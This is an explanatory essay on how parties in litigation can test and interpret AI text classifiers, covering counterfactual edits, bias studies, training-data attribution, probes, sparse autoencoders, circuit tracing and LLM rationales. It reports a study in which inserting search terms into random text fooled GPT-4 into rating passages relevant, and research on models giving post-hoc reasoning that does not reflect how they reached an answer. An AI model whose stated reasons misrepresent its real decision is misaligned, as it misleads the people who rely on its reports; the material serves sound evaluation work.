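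The defence can check this with control edits, such as adding ordinary typing errors ("thta" for "that") to the same 200 standard messages. If 23 messages then become flagged and 7 become unflagged, the classifier is probably reacting to unusual spelling in general. That would weaken the narrow claim about dialect, although people who write in dialect would still face more false alarms.

Control edits should change about as much text as the edits under test. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers to one medical question, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. They then repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice, matching the size of the paraphrases to the size of the edits. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were still significant, and none of those involved gender. The method could still detect an effect of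 gender when the question was whether the patient was male, since swapping the gender then changed 87% of the small model's answers.

An examiner who can obtain scores should compare them as well as the flags, because an edit can change a score without changing the flag. Yang and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B classify biographies as those of professors or nurses. Changing a biography to female consistently made "professor" less likely, but the shift was so small compared with the usual spread of scores that the answer rarely changed. Similarly, if dialect raised many of the invented classifier's scores from 0.40 to 0.60, the flags would not change, because the threshold is 0.80.

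### Contrast sets and other methods

The dialect test uses edits that should not change the result, whereas contrast sets mostly use small edits that should. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), specialists made edits of this kind to test examples from ten standard datasets, spending one to three minutes on most of them. On film reviews, BERT classified 93.8% of the originals correctly but only 84.2% of the edited versions, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored about 94% on both, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

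Gardner and colleagues warn that edits written while watching a model's output will be biased towards that model's quirks. They add that a contrast set can expose a model's errors, but passing one does not prove the model right, because nobody can test every similar text. For the invented message, a suitable contrast would be "he sleeps tonight, fever's gone". If the classifier still gives this version 0.90, its score does not reflect plain evidence that the message is about a sick child.

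Similar pairs exist for legal text. *PROSE* (2026) instructs a language model to turn the facts of a guilty case into those of an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence. The edit may not add people or events. If the accused repeated the crime, the change has to cover every act that would be enough to convict. Without that rule, a classifier could correctly predict guilt from an act the edit had left in place.

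CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, brings three kinds of test together:

- simple examples with known answers,
- invariance tests, where an edit should not change the result, and
- directional tests, where an edit should move the result a certain way.

All three kinds of test work without access to the model's internals, and invariance and directional tests don't need correct labels for the original texts either. The dialect test is an invariance test, but it could also measure false alarms because its examiner had the messages labelled. When the researchers changed people's names in tweets sent to airlines, the sentiment classification changed in 2.4% of tests on Microsoft's commercial system, 9.1% on Amazon's and 15.1% on Google's. Those systems were from 2019, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of edit to large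 language models.

Developers can also train on edited texts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), online workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the verdict, changing no more than necessary. An LSTM trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. After training on both, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewritten reviews correctly.

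Training a classifier on pairs of original and edited texts may correct its response only to the kinds of edits in those pairs. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives the example of a pair in which only the verb changes, from "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such pairs may learn to rely only on verbs. If a vendor says it has trained away a dialect effect, the opposing party should test the model with dialect features that were not in the training pairs.

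Software can also search for the smallest edit that changes a classification, as in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020). Such a search might find that adding a full stop to "he sleeps tonight" takes the invented score below the threshold. This would give the defence a suspicion it might never have thought of. But the search selected the full stop because it worked on this message, so a fair test of full stops needs new messages.

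### Dialect, names and legal facts in language models

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is the study closest to the invented dialect test. It started with 17,479 real tweets in African American English, which Gemini 3 Flash translated into standard American English and then back. Six downloadable language models, with 14 to 70 billion weights, labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral.

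The second translation served as a control. If a model labels two dialect versions of a tweet differently, its label for the standard version is weak evidence of how dialect affects it. The main comparison therefore included only tweets whose two dialect versions got the same label and whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers. Even among these tweets, the standard version got a different label in 13% of cases for Gemma 3, the most consistent model, and 48% for Llama 3.1, the least consistent.

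The figure for Llama 3.1 probably includes a lot of general instability, since the model gave all three versions the same label for only 28% of tweets. The study shows that these models often label the two versions differently, but it did not measure whether the dialect versions received worse labels, which a defendant who claims unfair treatment would also need to know.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found a much smaller effect from names. It tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on short cases from ten fields such as criminal justice and hiring. Changing names and other signs of race or gender altered 2.2% of decisions, compared with 5.8% for changing credentials and 5.0% for rewording the same facts more positively or negatively. Control edits to punctuation or single words altered about 5%, so the effect of names was no larger than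 the noise.

That result doesn't clear every model, because a noise level of 5% is evidently too high for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed its decision in only 1.3% of all the test pairs. Basu and Chakraborty also gave each model only ten cases for each combination of field and edit in the main test. An examiner should measure the noise for the disputed model and use far more cases from the relevant field.

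The largest of these tests on legal text is *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed details in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. They excluded cases where the detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen language models then proposed sentences for the defendants.

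Hu and colleagues distinguish inconsistency, where an edit changes the model's sentence in any direction, from bias, where it systematically shifts sentences in one direction. On average, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, 14 of 15 models showed more biased effects than chance would explain. The comparison with chance was necessary because the study tested 65 kinds of detail, and some could appear biased by chance. Similarly, a defence team that tests 20 unfounded suspicions at the usual 0.05 level should expect about one "significant" result, so it has to disclose all 20 tests.

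In document review, a party might suspect that the tool selects any document containing the search terms. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs for this behavior by inserting search queries into 100-word passages of random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o was much more resistant. Both models are now old, but a party can run the same test on a current review tool.

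### What the test offers an opposing party

Edits can test only the reasons that someone has thought of. A classifier could pass every test for dialect and still flag messages because they are short. Many different edits can also reverse the same label. When two workers rewrote the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%. For "he sleeps tonight", changing "sleeps" to "eats" and changing "he" to "the baby" might each bring the score below the threshold, in which case neither word would be the only reason for the flag.

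The test also requires repeated access to the disputed model. The dialect test takes 400 runs and the control edits take another 200, all on the version that produced the evidence. The vendor may have replaced that version, and access to it can be disputed.

Even so, this is often the most useful test for an opposing party, because it can address the allegation without the model's weights, its training data or any explanation software. The party can write its pairs, commit to them in advance and ask the other side to run them. A judge can read the pairs and follow the count. A heat map of the same messages might or might not highlight "dat", depending on the baseline, and would not give the false-alarm rate for either spelling.

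The other side can also argue that a particular edit changed the meaning, or run control edits of its own. If changing the spelling in the defendant's message hardly changes its score, his lawyers can drop the dialect argument before the trial and look for a better one.

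## Tracing a score to training examples and internal features

An opposing party can test edits using only the classifier's scores, but two other investigations need the developer's cooperation. An expert can use the training data to investigate which examples led the invented classifier to give "he sleeps tonight" a score of 0.90, and the model's weights to investigate what it computed between receiving the message and producing the score.

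### Retraining without an example

The most direct way to find out whether a training example affected a score is to retrain the classifier without it. Suppose the invented training data included "he sleeps forever tonight", with the label "threat". Without that sentence, a retrained classifier gives the disputed message a score of 0.86 instead of 0.90. The expert then retrains on the full data with a different random seed and gets 0.84. Changing the seed alone lowered the score by 0.06, so the drop of 0.04 could easily be chance.

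Removing one example also tells the expert little if many others taught the same lesson. If 400 training sentences use "sleep" as code for death, removing one leaves 399. It makes more sense to remove the whole group and repeat the training with several seeds. The invented results might be:

| Training data | Scores from five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 0.90, 0.84, 0.93, 0.79, 0.88 | 0.87 |
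| Without the 400 "sleep" sentences | 0.31, 0.22, 0.45, 0.28, 0.37 | 0.33 |

The two sets of scores don't overlap. If removing 400 random sentences has no such effect, the "sleep" sentences evidently taught the pattern.

Even this result describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while the dispute is about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that most methods for tracing training data have this limitation. Learning how an example affected a specific model requires repeating that model's training exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples.

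Training a BERT-type classifier ten times is feasible, but retraining it once for each sentence would take tens of thousands of runs, which is impractical. Even checking selected groups of sentences can take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU hours of retraining to check which sentences had taught language models certain grammatical rules.

### Influence functions and cheaper substitutes

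Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without any retraining:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is the training example, *z′* is the disputed message and *L* is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss for *z* would rise if that weight increased. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, changing the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so removing *z* changes the weights very little. If the disputed message has the label "threat", a positive result means that removing *z* would raise the message's loss and so lower its score.

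To see what the Hessian does, suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the disputed message, (2, 0) for training example A and (0, 2) for training example B. Multiplying the message's gradient by each example's, weight by weight, and adding the products gives 4 for A and 2 for B. If the loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, the formula divides the first weight's product by 4. A's score falls to 1 and B's stays at 2, so B now ranks above A.

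Gradient comparison leaves out the Hessian, so it takes less compute, and it would rank A first. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) calculated in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that storing the full Hessian for BERT would take about 12 petabytes. Practical influence functions therefore approximate the Hessian or cover only the last few layers.

The formula also assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks usually break these assumptions and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested the method on image classifiers. The estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones.

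Another approach follows an example's effect through the recorded steps of training, so an expert who uses it needs the training log as well as the data. This approach avoids the assumption about a minimum. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared its estimates with the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The existing method assumed a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, which developers now use to train most models. On two language models, its estimates correlated with the real effects at only 0.16 to 0.48. A version that accounted for AdamW reached 0.28 to 0.84, and did best when training changed the weights in small steps.

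The simplest substitute is a nearest-neighbour search. The expert compares the vector from which the classifier computes its score with the corresponding vector for every training example, and lists the closest examples. Closeness doesn't show that an example influenced the score, but the method worked surprisingly well on BERT classifiers. For each of 50 film-review sentences, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked examples from the training data and retrained the classifier. The probability of the original classification fell by 0.54 with the best neighbour method, 0.53 with influence functions and 0.02 with random removal. On sentence pairs from MNLI, influence functions did better, lowering the probability by 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the neighbour method.

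Removing only 50 training examples lowered the film-review probabilities by 0.03 to 0.11, depending on the method. No handful of sentences was responsible for these classifications, and a threat score might depend on just as many training examples.

The neighbour search was also better than influence functions at exposing a known shortcut. When BERT wrongly concluded that one sentence followed from another because they shared words, the training pairs that two of the three neighbour methods ranked highest had an average word overlap of about 0.56. The pairs that influence functions ranked highest averaged 0.43, close to the 0.40 for random pairs. Comparing gradients by direction alone did as well as the neighbour search.

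These are the costs for one disputed text. The BERT timings come from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used a graphics card from 2015:

| Method | What the expert needs | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Data and training code | One full run per group and seed |
| Influence functions, top five layers of BERT | Data and weights | About 5 minutes |
| Influence functions, last layer only | Data and weights | Under 0.01 seconds |
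| Nearest neighbours | Data and the model's internal vectors | Under 0.0001 seconds |
| MAGIC | Data, code and an exact record of training | Three to five times the original training |

### The newest tests of data tracing

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training examples when those examples are known. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once on all the data and once without any sentence that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences came from the removed set.

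Influence methods scored up to 86% on sentences such as "There are few cars", but no more than 30% on reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". On facts, their best score was 35% with a collection of freely usable texts and 26% with Wikipedia. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to use "himself" for a boy. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. Very short fragments also ranked high, partly because of how the method adjusts for gradient size. This flaw is worrying for anyone tracing a classification of chat messages, which are often short.

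These results come from a favourable set-up, because the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more each supported a correct sentence than a nearly identical wrong one. An examiner could pair "he sleeps tonight" with "he eats tonight", but only after deciding to investigate the word "sleeps". Without such pairs, the method could not reliably find the relevant training sentences for reflexives. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes in tracing could lead to "unwarranted blame", which in a criminal case might fall on the officer who labelled the top-ranked sentence.

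The choice of method also affects which training documents rank highest. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on language models fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal vectors, vectors from a separate model, and shared words. For pairs of training documents, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between methods that used different kinds, most predictions were no more than 65% accurate. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. They studied text generation,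 so agreement may be different for classifiers.

The most accurate method in these studies is MAGIC, which replays the entire training run to calculate the influence of training examples exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data for a language model with two billion weights, retrained the model, and compared the results with their predictions. The correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20% of the data.

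MAGIC could in principle trace a single score from a fine-tuned classifier to its training examples with a reasonable amount of computation. But it works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training, and many standard training procedures don't meet that condition. The developer must also have kept everything needed to repeat the training run. A developer who still has the data but not the random seed or the order of the examples can't use MAGIC on the model in dispute.

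### Reading the training data

An expert can tell a court much of what it needs to know about the training data without calculating influence, beginning with where the examples came from. Suppose the invented data contain 500 sentences with "sleep", all from the phones of suspected gang members, and 300 of them (60%) are threats. If investigators then use the trained classifier on an ordinary family's phone, where nearly all messages with "sleep" are about sleeping, they should expect false alarms.

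The search words used to select the examples matter just as much, as with the signal words behind the Dutch model. The expert can count how many threats in the data contain none of those words. If only 12 of the 20,000 sentences are such threats, the classifier had almost no chance to learn threats in any other vocabulary. Random sentences from the same phones would show which threats the search words missed.

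The labels also need checking. The labellers may have seen each message alone or within its conversation, and they may have known that someone was later killed. An officer who knows about a murder will probably read "he sleeps tonight" differently from one who doesn't. If two people labelled the same sentences, the expert can measure how far they agreed beyond chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

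Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two officers label 200 sentences. Both call 60 of them threats and 100 harmless. They disagree on the other 40, with only the first officer calling 25 of them threats and only the second calling the remaining 15 threats. They agree on 80% of the sentences but would agree on about 52% by chance, so kappa is 0.58. Agreement can be lower on the examples most relevant to the disputed message. If 25 of the 40 disagreements are among 50 sentences with "sleep", the officers disagreed on half of those examples.

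Labels are sometimes wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The models' majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels. The models may have made some of the errors, but many sentences labelled "grammatical" plainly weren't.

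Using a tool for studying a model's internals, Kantamneni and colleagues also found a flaw in a dataset used to train detectors of AI-written text. The machine-written passages usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space, so a detector could do well on this dataset by looking at the last character. Counting the final characters would also have revealed the flaw.

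To find out whether the classifier uses a suspicious pattern, the expert still has to edit the pattern out of some texts or retrain the classifier without it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a model's internal vectors contain a particular piece of information. To find out whether the invented threat classifier registers that a message is about a child, an expert would:

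1. Collect messages, some about children and some not, and label them.
2. Run each message through the threat classifier and save its vector *h* from one layer.
3. Train a simple formula, usually $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, to predict the label from the vector. Here σ is the sigmoid function, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the training adjusts.
4. Test the formula on new messages.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, the vectors contain the information, though the model may not use it, as Madsen and colleagues warn. Suppose the last layer has just two numbers: $h_1$ is 1 for a coded reference to death, and $h_2$ is 1 for a mention of a child. The classifier then computes

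$$z = 2.2\,h_1 + 0\,h_2$$

A probe would read $h_2$ perfectly even though $h_2$ has no effect on the score. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't prove that the classifier "takes account of children", as a vendor might claim. The probe would be just as accurate if the classifier classified every message about a sleeping baby as a threat.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the expert decides to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to break a model's vectors into meaningful parts without being told what they are. It addresses the problem that a single unit in a vector usually helps represent many unrelated things. The basic version works like this:

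1. Collect the vectors that the model produces for a large body of text.
2. Convert each vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *a*, called features, with negative values set to zero: $a = \max(0, W_1 h + b_1)$.
3. Rebuild the vector from the features: $\hat h = W_2 a + b_2$.
4. Adjust the weights to make $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$ as small as possible.
5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and give it a name.

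The first term in step 4 rewards an accurate copy of the vector. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero for any one text. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

The feature names in step 5 are guesses, often made by a language model. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, though its automatically generated name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature seemed to detect mentions of a living room. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it responded mainly to the English phrase. A feature that an expert has named "death threats" could similarly miss a suspect's threats in another language.

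Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether these features make better probes. They used 113 classification tasks, ranging from grammar to spotting front-page headlines, and the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion weights. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary probing methods on validation data, then added probes built on sparse autoencoder features and chose again. The new probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on test data fell slightly. The new probes brought no overall gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often performed worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts.

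An earlier report had found an advantage for such probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the new probes use every token in a text while the ordinary ones used only the last. The new probes did better on 19.6% of tasks in that comparison, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

The researchers don't reject sparse autoencoders altogether, and probing accuracy only indirectly tests whether the features are meaningful. Still, a vendor who relies on sparse autoencoders should explain what they revealed that a simple probe would have missed.

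### Intervening on a feature

To find out whether the model uses a feature, an expert has to change it and see what happens to the score. Setting a feature to zero is called ablation, and adding to it is called steering. Suppose the expert runs "he sleeps tonight" through the invented classifier, replaces one layer's vector with the autoencoder's copy, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation:

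| Change to the features | Score |
|---|---|
| None, original vector | 0.90 |
| None, autoencoder's copy | 0.84 |
| "Coded death" set to zero | 0.25 |
| "Child" set to zero | 0.83 |

The imperfect copy alone lowers the score by 0.06, to 0.84, so the expert should measure the other changes from 0.84. Removing the "coded death" feature lowers the score by 0.59. If removing other features of similar strength usually changes it by about 0.03, the larger drop is good evidence that the model used this feature for this message. The name "coded death" is still a guess, because the feature might respond to any message about sleep.

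When ablating a feature has no effect, the conclusion is weaker because other parts of the model may make up for the missing feature, or the information may be spread over many features that each contribute a little.

A model can have tens of thousands of features, so experts would like attribution methods to pick out the important ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, tested how well this works on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million weights, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. The researchers trained two probes on the features to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. They then steered 116 of the features one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the language model's next-word prediction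 between "wonderful" and "awful".

The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its real effect was 0.26 for one probe and 0.28 for the other, so the SHAP ranking accounted for only about 7 or 8% of the variation in the ranking of real effects. SHAP also failed to recover the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The plain weights of the simpler probe did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41, but were poor at identifying which features mattered most.

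An expert relying on SHAP could therefore pick out a "child" feature as important without knowing whether it raised or lowered the threat score. The defence and the prosecution would draw opposite conclusions from those two possibilities.

The study may understate how well SHAP works. The researchers used SHAP to explain the probes but measured the effects on the language model's choice of words, and the probes may have relied on features that the language model didn't use to choose words. In a dispute over a classifier, an expert can avoid this mismatch by measuring the change in the classifier's own score.

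### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to identify the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour. The parts are usually attention calculations and the small networks between them, and the circuit also includes the connections that carry information from one to another. Most methods build on activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

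1. Run the original text, for example "he sleeps tonight", and save every internal result. The invented score is 0.90.
2. Run a version without the feature of interest, such as "he eats tonight", which scores 0.15.
3. Run the original again, but replace the output of one part with its output from the second run.

If the score in the third run drops to 0.40, that part accounts for much of the difference between "sleeps" and "eats". The expert can also put a part's original output into the run with "eats" and check whether the score rises.

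Automated methods repeat this for thousands of connections, or estimate the effects from gradients, and keep the connections that matter most. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the usual measure of how well the resulting circuit reproduces the model:

$$\Phi = \frac{M_C(x_1) - M(x_0)}{M(x_1) - M(x_0)}$$

$M(x_1)$ and $M(x_0)$ are the full model's outputs for the original and altered texts. $M_C(x_1)$ is the output when only the circuit responds to the original text and every other connection keeps its value from the altered text. If the invented circuit gives 0.80, Φ is (0.80 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

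The way an expert tests a circuit can greatly change the result. Makou and colleagues found that some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, including connections the method had rejected, which raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points. Counsel should ask which connections were active in the test.

The circuit also depends on the texts used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. For a threat classifier, the circuit behind "he sleeps tonight" might therefore differ from the one behind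 "tonight he'll be sleeping". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit reflects the method and the sample of texts as well as the model, and adds that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

### Several accounts of the same behaviour

Two experts could each find a circuit that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly and still disagree about how the model works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

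The researchers tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that followed the rule perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logical steps, such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 valid descriptions per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also tried starting from a proposed series of steps and searching for it in the network. This didn't narrow the explanations to one either, because they tried two different proposals and found perfect matches for both. None of the networks they tested had exactly one valid circuit description.

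A text classifier is very different from a network that computes XOR. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of valid descriptions, so a model that does many things may have fewer of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not apply to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

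Circuits with few connections in common may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one simple task, copying a token from earlier in the text, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules and confirmed that their tests could tell the rules apart. An expert should therefore try each circuit on the other's texts before claiming that the two differ.

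Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several valid explanations of a model may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control it. A court could accept evidence that removing a certain feature lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.25, because every correct explanation must be consistent with that result. It should be more careful with testimony that the classifier "first recognised the slang and then checked the time", since a different series of steps might fit the same results equally well.

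### The missing error rates

None of these studies measured how often an expert using such tools would give the wrong reason for a text classifier's output. To measure that, researchers would need many classifiers for which they knew the real reasons for the outputs. Experts who did not know those reasons would use the tools to explain individual classifications, and the researchers would count the wrong answers.

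For training data, the closest evidence comes from Sindlinger and colleagues. Even with the best method for each pattern or collection of facts, 14% to 74% of the top-ranked sentences came from outside the set that had made the difference. Those figures are for small language models, and some of the sentences from outside the set were indirectly relevant. The October 2026 study of SHAP does concern text classification, but it reports correlations for one small model and one task. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how accurately probes classify text, not whether a model uses what the probes find.

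An expert can still report what happened to the disputed score when she removed a feature or retrained the classifier without a group of sentences, and another expert with the same access can repeat the test. If she also testifies that the classifier flagged the message because it understood the slang, she cannot say how often such conclusions are wrong.

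## Asking a language model for its reasons

A prompted language model can explain its label in words, so no expert has to study its vectors or circuits. Suppose a system labels "he sleeps tonight" a threat and adds, "'Sleeps' is a known euphemism for killing, and 'tonight' sets a time." This explanation is easier to read than a heat map, but nothing in the way the model generates text forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the label.

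### What one review product supplies

Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, last changed in September 2026, is the vendor's own documentation for a document-review tool called aiR for Review. According to the vendor, the tool supplies for each document:

- a prediction, such as relevant or not relevant,
- a score from 0 to 4,
- a rationale for that score and prediction,
- a "consideration", which sets out assumptions or further facts that could reverse the prediction, and
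- up to five quotations from the document, or one per issue when the tool sorts documents by issue.

The tool must supply a quotation for any document that scores 2 (borderline) or more, and Relativity treats a missing quotation as an error. Documents the tool marks as not relevant usually have no quotation. An opposing party that wants to know why the tool left a document out therefore has less to check than the party reading the documents it found.

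Scores can also change when the tool runs again on the same document. Relativity describes the changes as slight, typically between neighbouring levels such as 1 and 2. But a change from 1 to 2 turns "not relevant" into "borderline", which may decide whether anyone reads the document. Since each run produces its own rationale, the same document would then have one rationale for leaving it out and another for looking at it.

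### What a reader can verify about a quotation

A text search can show whether the quotation is in the document. aiR for Review runs this check itself and replaces the score with −1 if it can't find the words or if they came from the user's instructions. Relativity says that real failures are extremely rare and that spreadsheets and forms often trigger false alarms.

A lawyer can judge whether the quotation supports the label without knowing anything about the model. But she needs to read the surrounding text, in case it contains something like the earlier line about the baby's fever.

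A reader cannot tell from a quotation whether it caused the label. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document. The citation is correct whether the model used the document or produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. Similarly, a review tool might label an email as relevant because of the sender's name and then quote a suitable sentence from the email.

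### Agreement with human highlighting

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested whether language models pick out the same passages as people. They used two collections from INEX, a research project on search, in which people had highlighted all the relevant text in Wikipedia articles. The collections cover 120 search topics and contain 10,329 pairs of a topic and a relevant article. The researchers gave each model six worked examples, asked it to extract the relevant text, and measured the overlap with the human highlighting:

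| Model | Share of the extract that people had highlighted (precision) | Share of the human highlighting that the model extracted (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46–56% | 60–71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53–62% | 67–84% |

The ranges cover both collections and three sets of worked examples. The recall figures overstate how well the models did, because both models tended to extract too much. With one set of examples, Llama extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Both models were less precise when only a small part of a long article was relevant. When the relevant text was in several separate places, GPT-4.1-mini's precision fell from 62% to 50%. Litigation documents often have both features, as when a long email chain contains two damaging sentences far apart.

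The researchers tested a third model, GPT-4o-mini, on articles they had chosen because the other two did worst on them. Its precision was 15–25%, compared with less than 8% for the other two, but almost any third model would have looked better on articles chosen this way.

The extracts were mostly word for word, and Saha and colleagues do not consider invented text a significant concern. Still, on one collection, about 11% of GPT-4.1-mini's extracts included at least 100 characters that did not match the article. A lawyer quoting an extract in a court filing should check it against the original.

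The study used one prompt to ask whether an article was relevant and a different prompt to ask for the relevant text, so the models were not explaining labels they had just given. As with heat maps, agreement with human highlighting tests only plausibility. Despite its subtitle, "Right for the Right Reason?", the study did not test what caused the models' labels.

### Reasons before the label and reasons after it

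A language model writes its output in order, so a rationale can influence a label only if it comes first. Let *x* be the document and instructions, *t* the rationale and *y* the label. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, gives the formula for a model that writes its reasons first:

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t)$$

The probability of the label depends on the rationale as well as the document. If the label comes first, the formula becomes

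$$p(y, t \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(t \mid x, y)$$

and the label's probability does not depend on the rationale at all. A rationale written afterwards might still describe the cause correctly, but it played no part in the decision.

Reasons written before an answer don't necessarily affect it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer determined before the model writes any reasoning. To check for this, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes such an experiment on Claude models, in which the effect of the reasoning varied substantially from task to task. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) mentions another method, which tests the model against a contrary rationale.

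For the invented message, an expert could replace the model's reasoning with "'Sleeps' refers to a baby" and let the model continue. If it still writes "threat", the original reasoning probably had little effect on the answer. If it writes "harmless", the reasoning affected the answer, but the expert still doesn't know why the model wrote about killing. The cause might be the word "sleeps", or a line in the instructions saying that the phone belonged to a suspected gang member.

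In its description of aiR for Review, Relativity does not specify whether the tool writes the label or the rationale first. An opposing party should ask for the full prompt and the output format, which would normally show the order. Many current models also write long reasoning before the visible answer, and the user may never see that reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, based on vendor documentation checked in May 2026, that OpenAI provided only summaries of it and that some Anthropic models left it out by default.

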